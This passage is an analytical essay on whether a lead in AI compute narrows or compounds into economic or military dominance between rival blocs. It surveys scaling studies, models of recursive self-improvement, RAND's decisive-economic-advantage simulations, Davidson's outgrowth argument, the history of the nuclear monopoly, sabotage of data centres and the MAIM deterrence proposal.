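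In 1999 a U.S. House Select Committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but that the computers were "not necessary to design nuclear warheads". Controls on the computers might have slowed the work or made the designs worse, but they could not stop China from designing warheads, because it could do that without the computers.

A delay is most useful if A can remove the danger before B reaches the same capability, for example by repairing a software flaw. Other dangers have no such remedy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for it, so A's better model might not protect A.

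### Abilities that depend on the opponent

A side whose opponent is improving must also improve to stay ahead. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect their sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points of Elo, the chess rating system, which is enough to beat the lower-rated model about 95 percent of the time. Within the range where this pattern held, only the ratio of compute mattered, so if A kept ten times its opponent's compute, it would keep winning about 95 percent of its games however much both sides' compute grew.

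Jones noticed that a lottery gives almost the same odds if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, and one with ten times as much wins ten times out of eleven. Good play might therefore amount to having a larger pool of strategies to choose from. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) also found that ratings rose with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

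Even in games like chess, whether extra compute keeps helping depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so making a chess program stronger no longer helps it against humans, though it still helps against other programs.

The advantage in Hex also ends once both sides play perfectly. On a nine-by-nine board, one consumer graphics card can train a model to nearly perfect play in about three hours, after which ten times the compute doesn't help. But each one-step increase in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A relative lead therefore lasts longest in contests that are too complicated for either side to master, or that keep getting more complicated.

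Sometimes only rank matters, as when a government gives a contract to whoever has the best model. The theorem does not cover such cases, because B's reward depends on A's performance as well as B's own. A could win every contract with a barely better model. But if luck also affects the outcome, A would win only slightly more than half of them with such a small lead.

### Cyber defence, drones and research

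A weaker defender may eventually be able to secure itself against cyberattacks. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. More investment at first helps the attacker, who can exploit the gaps in the defender's coverage, but at high levels it helps the defender, who eventually covers almost everything.

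The pattern can hold even if the attacker, A, always has ten times as much compute as the defender, B. Suppose B's software has 100 flaws, and a search of size x misses any given flaw with probability e^(−x). A can use any flaw it finds that B has not found and repaired.

| A's search | B's search | Flaws A finds | Flaws A can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 63 | 57 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 37 |
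| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

B becomes safe here because the number of flaws is fixed. If programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, B may never finish, and A's advantage could last. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result also assumes companies will invest in defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different model and is less hopeful. In that model, the defender's own investment makes the attacker's more effective, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it. The models' results differ too much to assume that cyber defence will converge.

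Attackers also benefit from things that have no upper limit, such as how many targets they can attack at once and how quickly they can exploit a new flaw. A's larger stock of chips would still help it with these, even if both blocs had the same model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may follow the same pattern as software, while missile defence probably doesn't. In combat between drones, the side with better control software should win more often as long as both sides' software keeps improving. But motors and sensors limit how fast a drone can react, so software advantages may eventually matter less than the number of drones each side can build.

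Research has both kinds of value. If B wants a particular vaccine or a better battery, having less compute means getting it later. If the blocs compete over how many discoveries they make each year, there is no maximum at which B would catch up, and A would keep advancing faster because its research effort is larger. B could still copy many of A's results, so its technology need not fall behind as fast as its discoveries do.

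### How long the long run takes

The theorem describes where the two sides end up, but not when they get there. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. They compare the frontier with a developer whose spending stays fixed after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. With their figures, the frontier's advantage in success on four-hour tasks reaches about 47 percentage points after five years and falls to about 3 points after twelve. Between years five and twelve, its advantage in time horizon grows from about 15-fold to about 600-fold.

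These illustrations assume that time horizons double every seven months. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, which would make both the peak and the convergence come earlier. China should also catch up sooner than a developer on a fixed budget would, because its spending is growing. But even if the gap is certain to close, the leader may have time to use its advantage first.

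Convergence also requires B's effective compute to keep growing. If A could deny B every new chip and every new method, B would stop improving and never catch up, even on a bounded measure. A is unlikely to manage this while Chinese factories make some chips and researchers publish some of their methods. If A keeps its best methods secret, convergence takes longer but still happens.

The case for convergence is weaker for newer ways of training. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap in loss to both models learning to predict the same human text, which contains only so much to learn. They are unsure whether the gap would also shrink for models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, because those models can acquire skills that human text does not teach. A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. Very little text involves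 arithmetic, for example, so being unable to add raises a model's loss only slightly.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best model's score on the MMLU-Pro test moved closer to the overall leader's. When they grouped models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they called the data inconclusive. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so even a clear narrowing would not have shown that the models were converging on measures without a maximum.

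The compute gap may not last either. Companies can keep increasing their spending on compute only if better models bring in enough revenue. If customers mostly need abilities that can improve only so far, they will have less and less reason to pay for the best model, and the leader may stop outspending its rivals. If customers will always pay more for models that can do longer tasks with fewer errors, the leader can keep buying more compute. Fogelson and colleagues therefore consider revenue an especially important measure of AI capability.

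## How an AI lead could compound into economic dominance

A lead in AI can sustain itself through revenue, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips to train better AI. It can also sustain itself if AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. If either loop works faster than rivals can imitate the leader, the leading bloc grows steadily richer relative to the follower, and the economic half of the fourth premise holds. But the research loop complicates any attempt to win by controlling chips.

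### Compute as a brake on the loop

If AI research depends on large experiments, a bloc with ten times its rival's chips will advance faster than the rival. But its AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results, so the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research will run slowly. If good ideas can replace experiments, the loop can run fast, but the rival also has talented researchers and can start it with few chips. Runaway research is therefore most likely in the case where chip controls matter less.

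Whitfill and Wu produce two conflicting estimates. Under one, research can accelerate without more chips. Under the other, which is probably closer to how frontier labs work, extra researchers can't make up for missing chips. If the second estimate is right, chip controls are more likely to work and a runaway lead is less likely.

A's lead in compute could keep widening its lead in AI, because AI researchers run on chips. Suppose experiments need little compute, AI does all the research, and A has ten times as many AI researchers as B. Suppose also that A progresses only about three times as fast, because some of the work is duplicated. A series of improvements that takes A two years then takes B about six. If the two start level, B falls another eight months behind each year, measured by how long ago A was at B's level, even if neither side buys more chips.

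The full argument depends on a research loop in which compute limits how many AI researchers a bloc can run but not the experiments they need, and in which B cannot copy what A's researchers find.

### How strong is the research loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) gives a test for whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It multiplies three numbers: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the feedback still helps, but each improvement is smaller than the last unless labs keep adding people and chips.

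The first number is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive. The paper's rough estimate is that each point has made it 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 10 percent improvement in algorithms makes research just under 6 percent more productive, but research would have to become 10 percent more productive for algorithms to keep improving at the same pace.

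The estimate of 9 percent relies on what engineers say about their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. Anthropic sells the model, and an engineer who finishes four times as many tasks doesn't make the whole lab progress four times as fast if something other than those tasks limits its progress. But the reported gains are rising, and the paper does not rule out that the loop will sustain itself in the near future.

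*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) is more favourable to the loop. In its model, AI must quickly take over more kinds of research task, or the remaining human tasks will slow the whole process. The amount of AI research each chip can do must also rise quickly, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks.

The model estimates how many times the limit set by human tasks and research output per chip each double when cumulative research effort doubles once. Both numbers must be above 1 for research to keep accelerating. The estimate for the limit set by human tasks is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for research output per chip is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When the model samples from the uncertain values, research keeps accelerating in 49 percent of cases, but in none of the fifth of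 cases with the slowest efficiency gains.

The 49 percent figure is probably too high, because the model leaves out the compute that labs need for training and experiments. The model also covers only one research effort, so it can't show that A would pull away from a rival that copied its efficiency gains.

Even if AI rapidly improved itself inside a lab, that might not make a country rich. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy pays for. AI could become very good at optimising code, where a computer can check each answer, but improve much more slowly at running a hospital. Self-improvement could also speed up progress only briefly. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, even a perfect programmer can only double its performance.

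### RAND's three gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, combines the research loop and the income loop in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. The term means that the two sides' resources have become extremely unequal, but unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader can dominate anyone.

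The model has a leader and a follower, which each produce a single good with capital, human workers and AI. It follows three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work the leader gives to AI. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. All of them are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gap in income per person is

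y = 0.3 × (capital gap) + 0.7 × (x + z)

If investors respond immediately to higher productivity, the capital gap equals x + z, and so does y. The gaps then change each year as follows:

- change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)
- change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. The outcome then depends on the other parameters. The table's last column gives the values for the scenario Sytsma calls the stable gap.

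| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Whether a technology gap shrinks or feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much experience of using AI improves it | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
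| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

A λ of −0.15 means that a gap would halve in four to five years if nothing else affected it. Sytsma bases some of these ranges on history. The range for λ₂, for example, comes from the four years that smartphones took to spread from 10 to 50 percent of people. For β and ρ, which strongly affect the model's results, he has no precedent and tries the full range from 0 to 1.

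The model divides into four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how fast capital adjusts.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | The lead widens if better AI and wider use reinforce each other faster than imitation erodes them | The lead widens if income buys hardware, and hardware improves AI, faster than imitation erodes them |
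| **Slow capital** | The same test applies, but incomes diverge later | The same loop operates, with delays that make the test more complicated |

Slow investment can therefore postpone the consequences of a widening technology gap, but it can't close the gap.

### Testing the stable gap

The stable-gap scenario shows how finely balanced such a system can be. With enough hardware, the lead closes only if the two decay rates, multiplied together, exceed the product of the two feedbacks:

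λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The left side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the lead would widen. Solving the equations gives a gap that doubles about every five years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a 20 percent lead would grow to 44 percent and then to 107 percent.

But at that speed the leader's deployment gap soon outgrows its hardware gap, and a different test applies. The leader can now learn only from the AI that its hardware can actually run, so the loop goes from income to hardware to better AI and back to income. With fast capital, the lead closes if

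λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ

Imitation would shrink the hardware gap by 15 percent a year, but spending out of higher income offsets a third of that, leaving a net 10 percent (0.10). The left side, 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, is then larger than the right side, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, so the lead closes. But it takes over 30 years to halve, so most of it remains after Sytsma's 20 years.

This test doesn't include the strength of the hardware shortage, τ, so even a mild shortage is enough to change the result as long as it limits deployment. But the result depends heavily on investment, μ. If μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, the two sides would be 0.0128 and 0.0130, and the lead would widen. Sytsma's range for μ roughly corresponds to spending 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, so the difference between a lead that fades and one that grows would be about 1.5 percent of GDP a year.

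A shortage of chips or electricity in the leading bloc slows the leader down at first. But if the leader can use its income to expand supply faster than the follower can, the shortage becomes what Sytsma calls a moat, a barrier that protects its lead.

### Four thousand simulations

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times over 20 years, picking each parameter at random from its range. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either fast or slowly. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio in 20 years, a difference far larger than any seen between large modern economies.

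| Head start | Lead closes (fast / slow capital) | Lead widens, but by less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gap widens or closes, but if the gap does widen, it becomes extreme sooner. If the model is right, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for matters less than whether the feedback loops are strong enough to extend it.

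These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not the chances of economic dominance. The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and λ₁ is positive in five eighths of it. A positive λ₁ means that a technology gap widens on its own, even before the leader deploys anything. Sytsma reached the upper end by taking another group's estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress, then assuming that half of the gain matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others imitate it. He makes it fairly clear that these are guesses.

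The results depend almost entirely on this parameter. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, so nearly 80 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent (82 runs) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a technology gap is self-reinforcing, and accepts the rest of the model, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time, rather than the roughly 50 percent seen across all runs.

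Of those 82 runs, 80 came from the loop between income and hardware. Sytsma describes this as proof that dominance doesn't require runaway research. It does show that the income loop can be enough, but it also suggests that this is rare unless the loop's feedbacks are unusually strong. In the runs where the lead widened without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, which would be valuable but which few people would call dominance.

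The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so a bloc can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to work alongside them. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage remains possible if people are still needed. But while AI does only a small part of the work, a given amount of extra deployment usually adds less to output, so incomes may take longer to diverge. He also assumes that followers imitate at the same rate however far ahead the leader gets. If they copied more intensely as they fell further behind, the gap would generally settle at a large but finite size.

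### When the follower fights back

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

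| Policy and strength | Technology gap feeds itself | Technology gap does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the income loop because it disrupts several of its links at once. But it does little against runaway research, because by then the technology gap is growing independently of hardware and customers. The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little.

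The policies in this table are the follower's. If the United States leads, the table describes what China might do to American hardware, most obviously by using its control of rare earths. It therefore does not support American chip controls, which are the leader's policy. Sytsma did not simulate those controls separately, but in the model they would work mainly by slowing imitation and adding to the leader's head start in hardware.

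Acting early helps the follower more than acting forcefully. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the runaway cases when the follower started it near the beginning, but only 11.5 percent when the follower started it at a fivefold gap. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with runaway research, and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took three years. A government that expected to fall that far behind within a decade would have good reason to act before it was sure this would happen, so trying to gain economic dominance is dangerous for the leader too.

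### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects the larger one to grow faster once AI and robots can do most work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so its growth would speed up as its economy got larger.

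His formula for an economy that starts at size Y₀ is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and k is 1/6000. At first, the larger bloc grows by 1 percent a year and the smaller one by two thirds of a percent.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
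| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc's share changes very little in the first 50 years. It reaches 86 percent only when the bloc is growing by 10 percent a year, and 98 percent only when it is growing by 100 percent a year. The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so it can only apply until growth meets some physical limit. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to produce nearly all of the world's output. He believes that is possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth nearly that much.

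Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the formula applies to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded freely without it, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, it would go from a third of that economy's size to eight thirds, or about 73 percent of world output.

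**Self-sufficiency.** No country can make everything a modern economy needs, and advanced chips are the clearest example. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but argues that if every country suffered equally, their shares of world output wouldn't change, and very fast growth might soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. This argument is less convincing for a leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers, as the United States does on TSMC and ASML. Those suppliers could reduce the leader's output by much more than it could reduce theirs, or sell to its rival.

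Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that AI would diffuse to other countries. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so AI would be most valuable when combined with them, and a German manufacturer using American AI would build its new robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to ban sales that profit American companies.

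Whether B can keep up with A depends on how well it copies A's advances. In Davidson's formula, each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its own output. Suppose B also gets half as much growth from A's advances as A does. Once A is much larger, B grows at about half A's rate, so while A's output rises a hundredfold, B's rises tenfold. Such copying would only delay A's dominance. To keep up, B has to gain as much from A's discoveries as A does, or copy them with so little effort that it can grow faster with fewer resources.

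Copying might also be too slow if the leader's technology changed completely every few months. If human engineers needed a year to understand a captured robot, the design would be obsolete by the time they finished. But followers would also use AI to copy, and if their AI were only slightly behind, they could probably copy much faster. The economic argument therefore depends on how long the capability lead is and how fast technology is advancing during that lead.

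If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent its own regions from breaking away. That argument fits a single country better than an American alliance, whose members have already seen Washington threaten them with import restrictions over chips.

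Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely to try is a coalition of the United States and its allies, extending today's chip controls. Even then, the lead could be temporary, because growth would stop once the leader reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to seize something its rivals could not later get. His example is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

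### Inventing or adopting

In these models, the country with the best AI is the natural leader, and the question is whether others can catch up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks history points instead to the country that most widely adopts technologies useful almost everywhere, such as machine tools, electricity and computers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues, against the common view, that such adoption matters more to a country's rise than inventing new technology and dominating the industries that grow up around it.

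Ding's strongest example is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led the new chemical industry and had superb scientists. But American firms in one industry after another adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and the United States became the leading economy. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it dominated memory chips and consumer electronics. Japan didn't, and Ding attributes this partly to computers spreading much more widely through the American economy, where universities trained far more people to write software.

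Wider adoption can outweigh better AI. Suppose A's AI makes the firms that use it 50 percent more productive and B's makes them 40 percent more productive. If AI reaches a fifth of A's economy and half of B's, A's output rises by 10 percent and B's by 20 percent. A could then lead at the frontier while losing ground to B economically, and Beijing's targets for spreading AI through its economy would matter at least as much as its models' scores. But setting targets doesn't guarantee that AI will spread. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory doesn't necessarily favour China.

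Ding's view is partly compatible with Sytsma's model. Deployment is one of Sytsma's three gaps, and a bloc with slightly worse AI could have the higher income if it used AI more widely. Sytsma also says that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. But in Sytsma's feedback loops, wider use leads to better AI and more hardware, while in Ding's cases adoption was slow and depended mostly on education and institutions that a few years of extra profit couldn't buy.

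Three cases are not many, and AI may differ from machine tools in two ways. Wide use of AI takes many chips, so a bloc that can't get them may be unable to adopt AI widely even if its firms are eager to. A state that controls compute could then restrict diffusion itself, which no state could do with the knowledge of how to use a lathe. AI might also help with its own adoption by rewriting a company's software or training its staff. If it could replace workers as completely as Sytsma assumes, a country would have much less need for the broad base of engineers that Ding considers decisive.

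So far, adoption looks more like Ding's history than Sytsma's simulations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. At that speed, a follower seven months behind would have years to match each of the leader's models before that model changed much in either economy.

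## Whether a lead could become military supremacy before rivals react

Armies could adopt AI faster than the economy does, because one government can decide to field a weapon while thousands of firms are still learning how to use AI. The best-known argument that a lead of months could be enough for military supremacy is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of a manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts.

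Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI taking over AI research, which could take systems from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. He imagined superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". For one bloc to dominate another in this way, it has to turn its better AI into weapons, field them before the other can respond, and prevent nuclear retaliation.

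### Stopping every missile

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes seriously the possibility that a lead in AI could become military supremacy before rivals react. AI might locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, so that the leading state could destroy them in a first strike, or it might help the leading state build a missile defence that stops every missile.

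State A would have to stop nearly all of state B's missiles to be confident that none gets through. Suppose B has 300 missiles, A destroys 95 percent of them on the ground, and A's defences shoot down 90 percent of the rest. Each missile has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that none gets through is only 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, A would have to cut each missile's chance of getting through to about one in 2,800.

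Real failures would not be independent. A cyberattack on B's command system might prevent every launch, or it might prevent none because B discovered it a week early. A couldn't rehearse the whole attack on the real target, so its leaders would be risking their cities on a prediction that the attack would work.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a rival state could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who cite him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), are less confident, and compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that fear of a first strike could make the rival quick to launch in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

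### How long the advantage would last

Suppose B's AI can design a new weapon L months after A's can. A needs F months to build and field the weapon, and B needs G months to field its own version or a defence. A has the advantage from month F to month L + G, so the advantage lasts L + G − F months.

If A and B each need two years to field a weapon and B's AI is seven months behind A's, A has the advantage from month 24 to month 31. Slow factories delay A's advantage but don't shorten it, because they delay B as well. But if B can field a defence in one year, the defence will be ready in month 19, before A has the weapon. B could also start work before its AI catches up, if its spies or satellites detect A's tests.

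Anthropic says a state can field new capabilities in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for software that runs on equipment an army already has, but fielding thousands of new interceptors would take much longer. Cyberattacks therefore fit Aschenbrenner's argument best, since A could use a new capability almost at once and B would have little warning. But a cyberattack that disabled B's power grid would still leave A exposed to any missiles that B could launch.

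### One step behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a rival would ever be weak enough for the leading state to dominate. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a state that has today's AI, but the rival will have AI almost as advanced as the leader's. If successive levels of capability are numbered, a state at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

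Current leads look more like one or two levels than fifteen. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, a seven-month lead means A's AI can handle tasks about five times as long as B's. That would help A's engineers a great deal, but it's hard to see how it would let A disarm a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. If military strength depends mainly on having many drones and other important weapons, A also needs the factories to make them.

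Aschenbrenner would reply that the research loop lets the leader make more progress in each month of its lead. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast once AI can do all of it, and B reaches that point seven months after A. In those seven months, A would make almost six years of progress at the old speed, which could put it many levels ahead. His argument therefore depends on the loop being both fast and hard to copy, and current estimates are too uncertain to show that this is likely.

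### Four years with the bomb

For about four years, only the United States had a weapon that seemed decisive. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949.

The United States had a monopoly on finished atomic bombs and the plants that made their explosive material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, also tried to secure the known supplies of high-grade uranium outside the Soviet Union. He thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading science advisers, had estimated in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the next month, having found uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and obtained the American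 design from spies.

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to dominate its rivals, partly because it had so few bombs. It had about a dozen in mid-1947 and perhaps 50 a year later, with few aircraft equipped to drop them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

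Stalin also doubted that the United States would use its bombs. In 1948, while only the United States had nuclear weapons, he blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans responded with an airlift. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union and that American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but no president ordered either attack.

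The American nuclear monopoly didn't bring a favourable settlement either. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, although the United States had already won the race to the bomb, and chose to build its own. This counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation that China will accept limits on AI once the United States is clearly going to win. In his plan, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI.

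AI differs from the atomic bomb in that it may speed up the research that improves it. Chips are also easier to control than uranium. Many countries turned out to have uranium in the ground, but a rival can't mine a substitute for ASML's lithography machines. A bloc that controls compute might therefore keep its lead for longer than the United States kept its atomic monopoly, and it could copy a cyberweapon far faster than anyone could build bombs in 1947.

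But the United States also faced an easier opponent in 1948 than it would in China today, which has hundreds of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had none, and American officials still didn't think they could defeat it easily. A numerical lead also mattered less once both sides had the bomb. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, yet every further Soviet bomb made an attack less attractive.

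### What a rival can do first

B can steal A's model before A's lead matures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no leading lab could reliably stop a determined state from doing this. They cite a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the most important operations of the best-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. B would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model on, but it might have enough to find the same software flaws that A finds and repair its own systems.

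B could also attack the data centres. Compute is bulky and concentrated, which makes it easy to find as well as easy to control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Researchers have already estimated the compute at a Huawei campus from satellite images, and governments have better satellites.

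B could more easily use sabotage to delay A than to overtake it. Suppose A's ten million chips sit in 20 equal data centres and B has one million chips. B would have to destroy 18 centres to equalise their chip counts. But if A is training its most advanced model in one centre, a single successful attack there could delay A by months, and a few such delays could use up a seven-month lead. A could retaliate against B's much smaller stock, so B would probably prefer an attack that looks like an accident.

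B could cut off most of A's future chips by blockading or invading Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Losing Taiwan would stop most of A's growth but leave it with the chips it has. If A stayed at ten million chips and B added 900,000 in the first year, B would need ten years to catch up at a constant rate, or about three and a half if its output doubled every year. American controls also reduce the number of chips China gets from Taiwan, so China would lose less if production there stopped.

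An attack on Taiwan would be very risky, and bargaining is safer. Beijing also has political reasons for wanting the island that are unrelated to chips. China has already used rare earths to get one American export rule suspended, and it could offer to keep supplying them in return for chips or for limits on military AI. It should bargain early, though, because a state leading in AI has little reason to make concessions once it no longer needs China's minerals or fears its missiles.

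### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for superintelligence that could give it power over everyone else, a rival disables the project. The first state knows this and therefore doesn't try.

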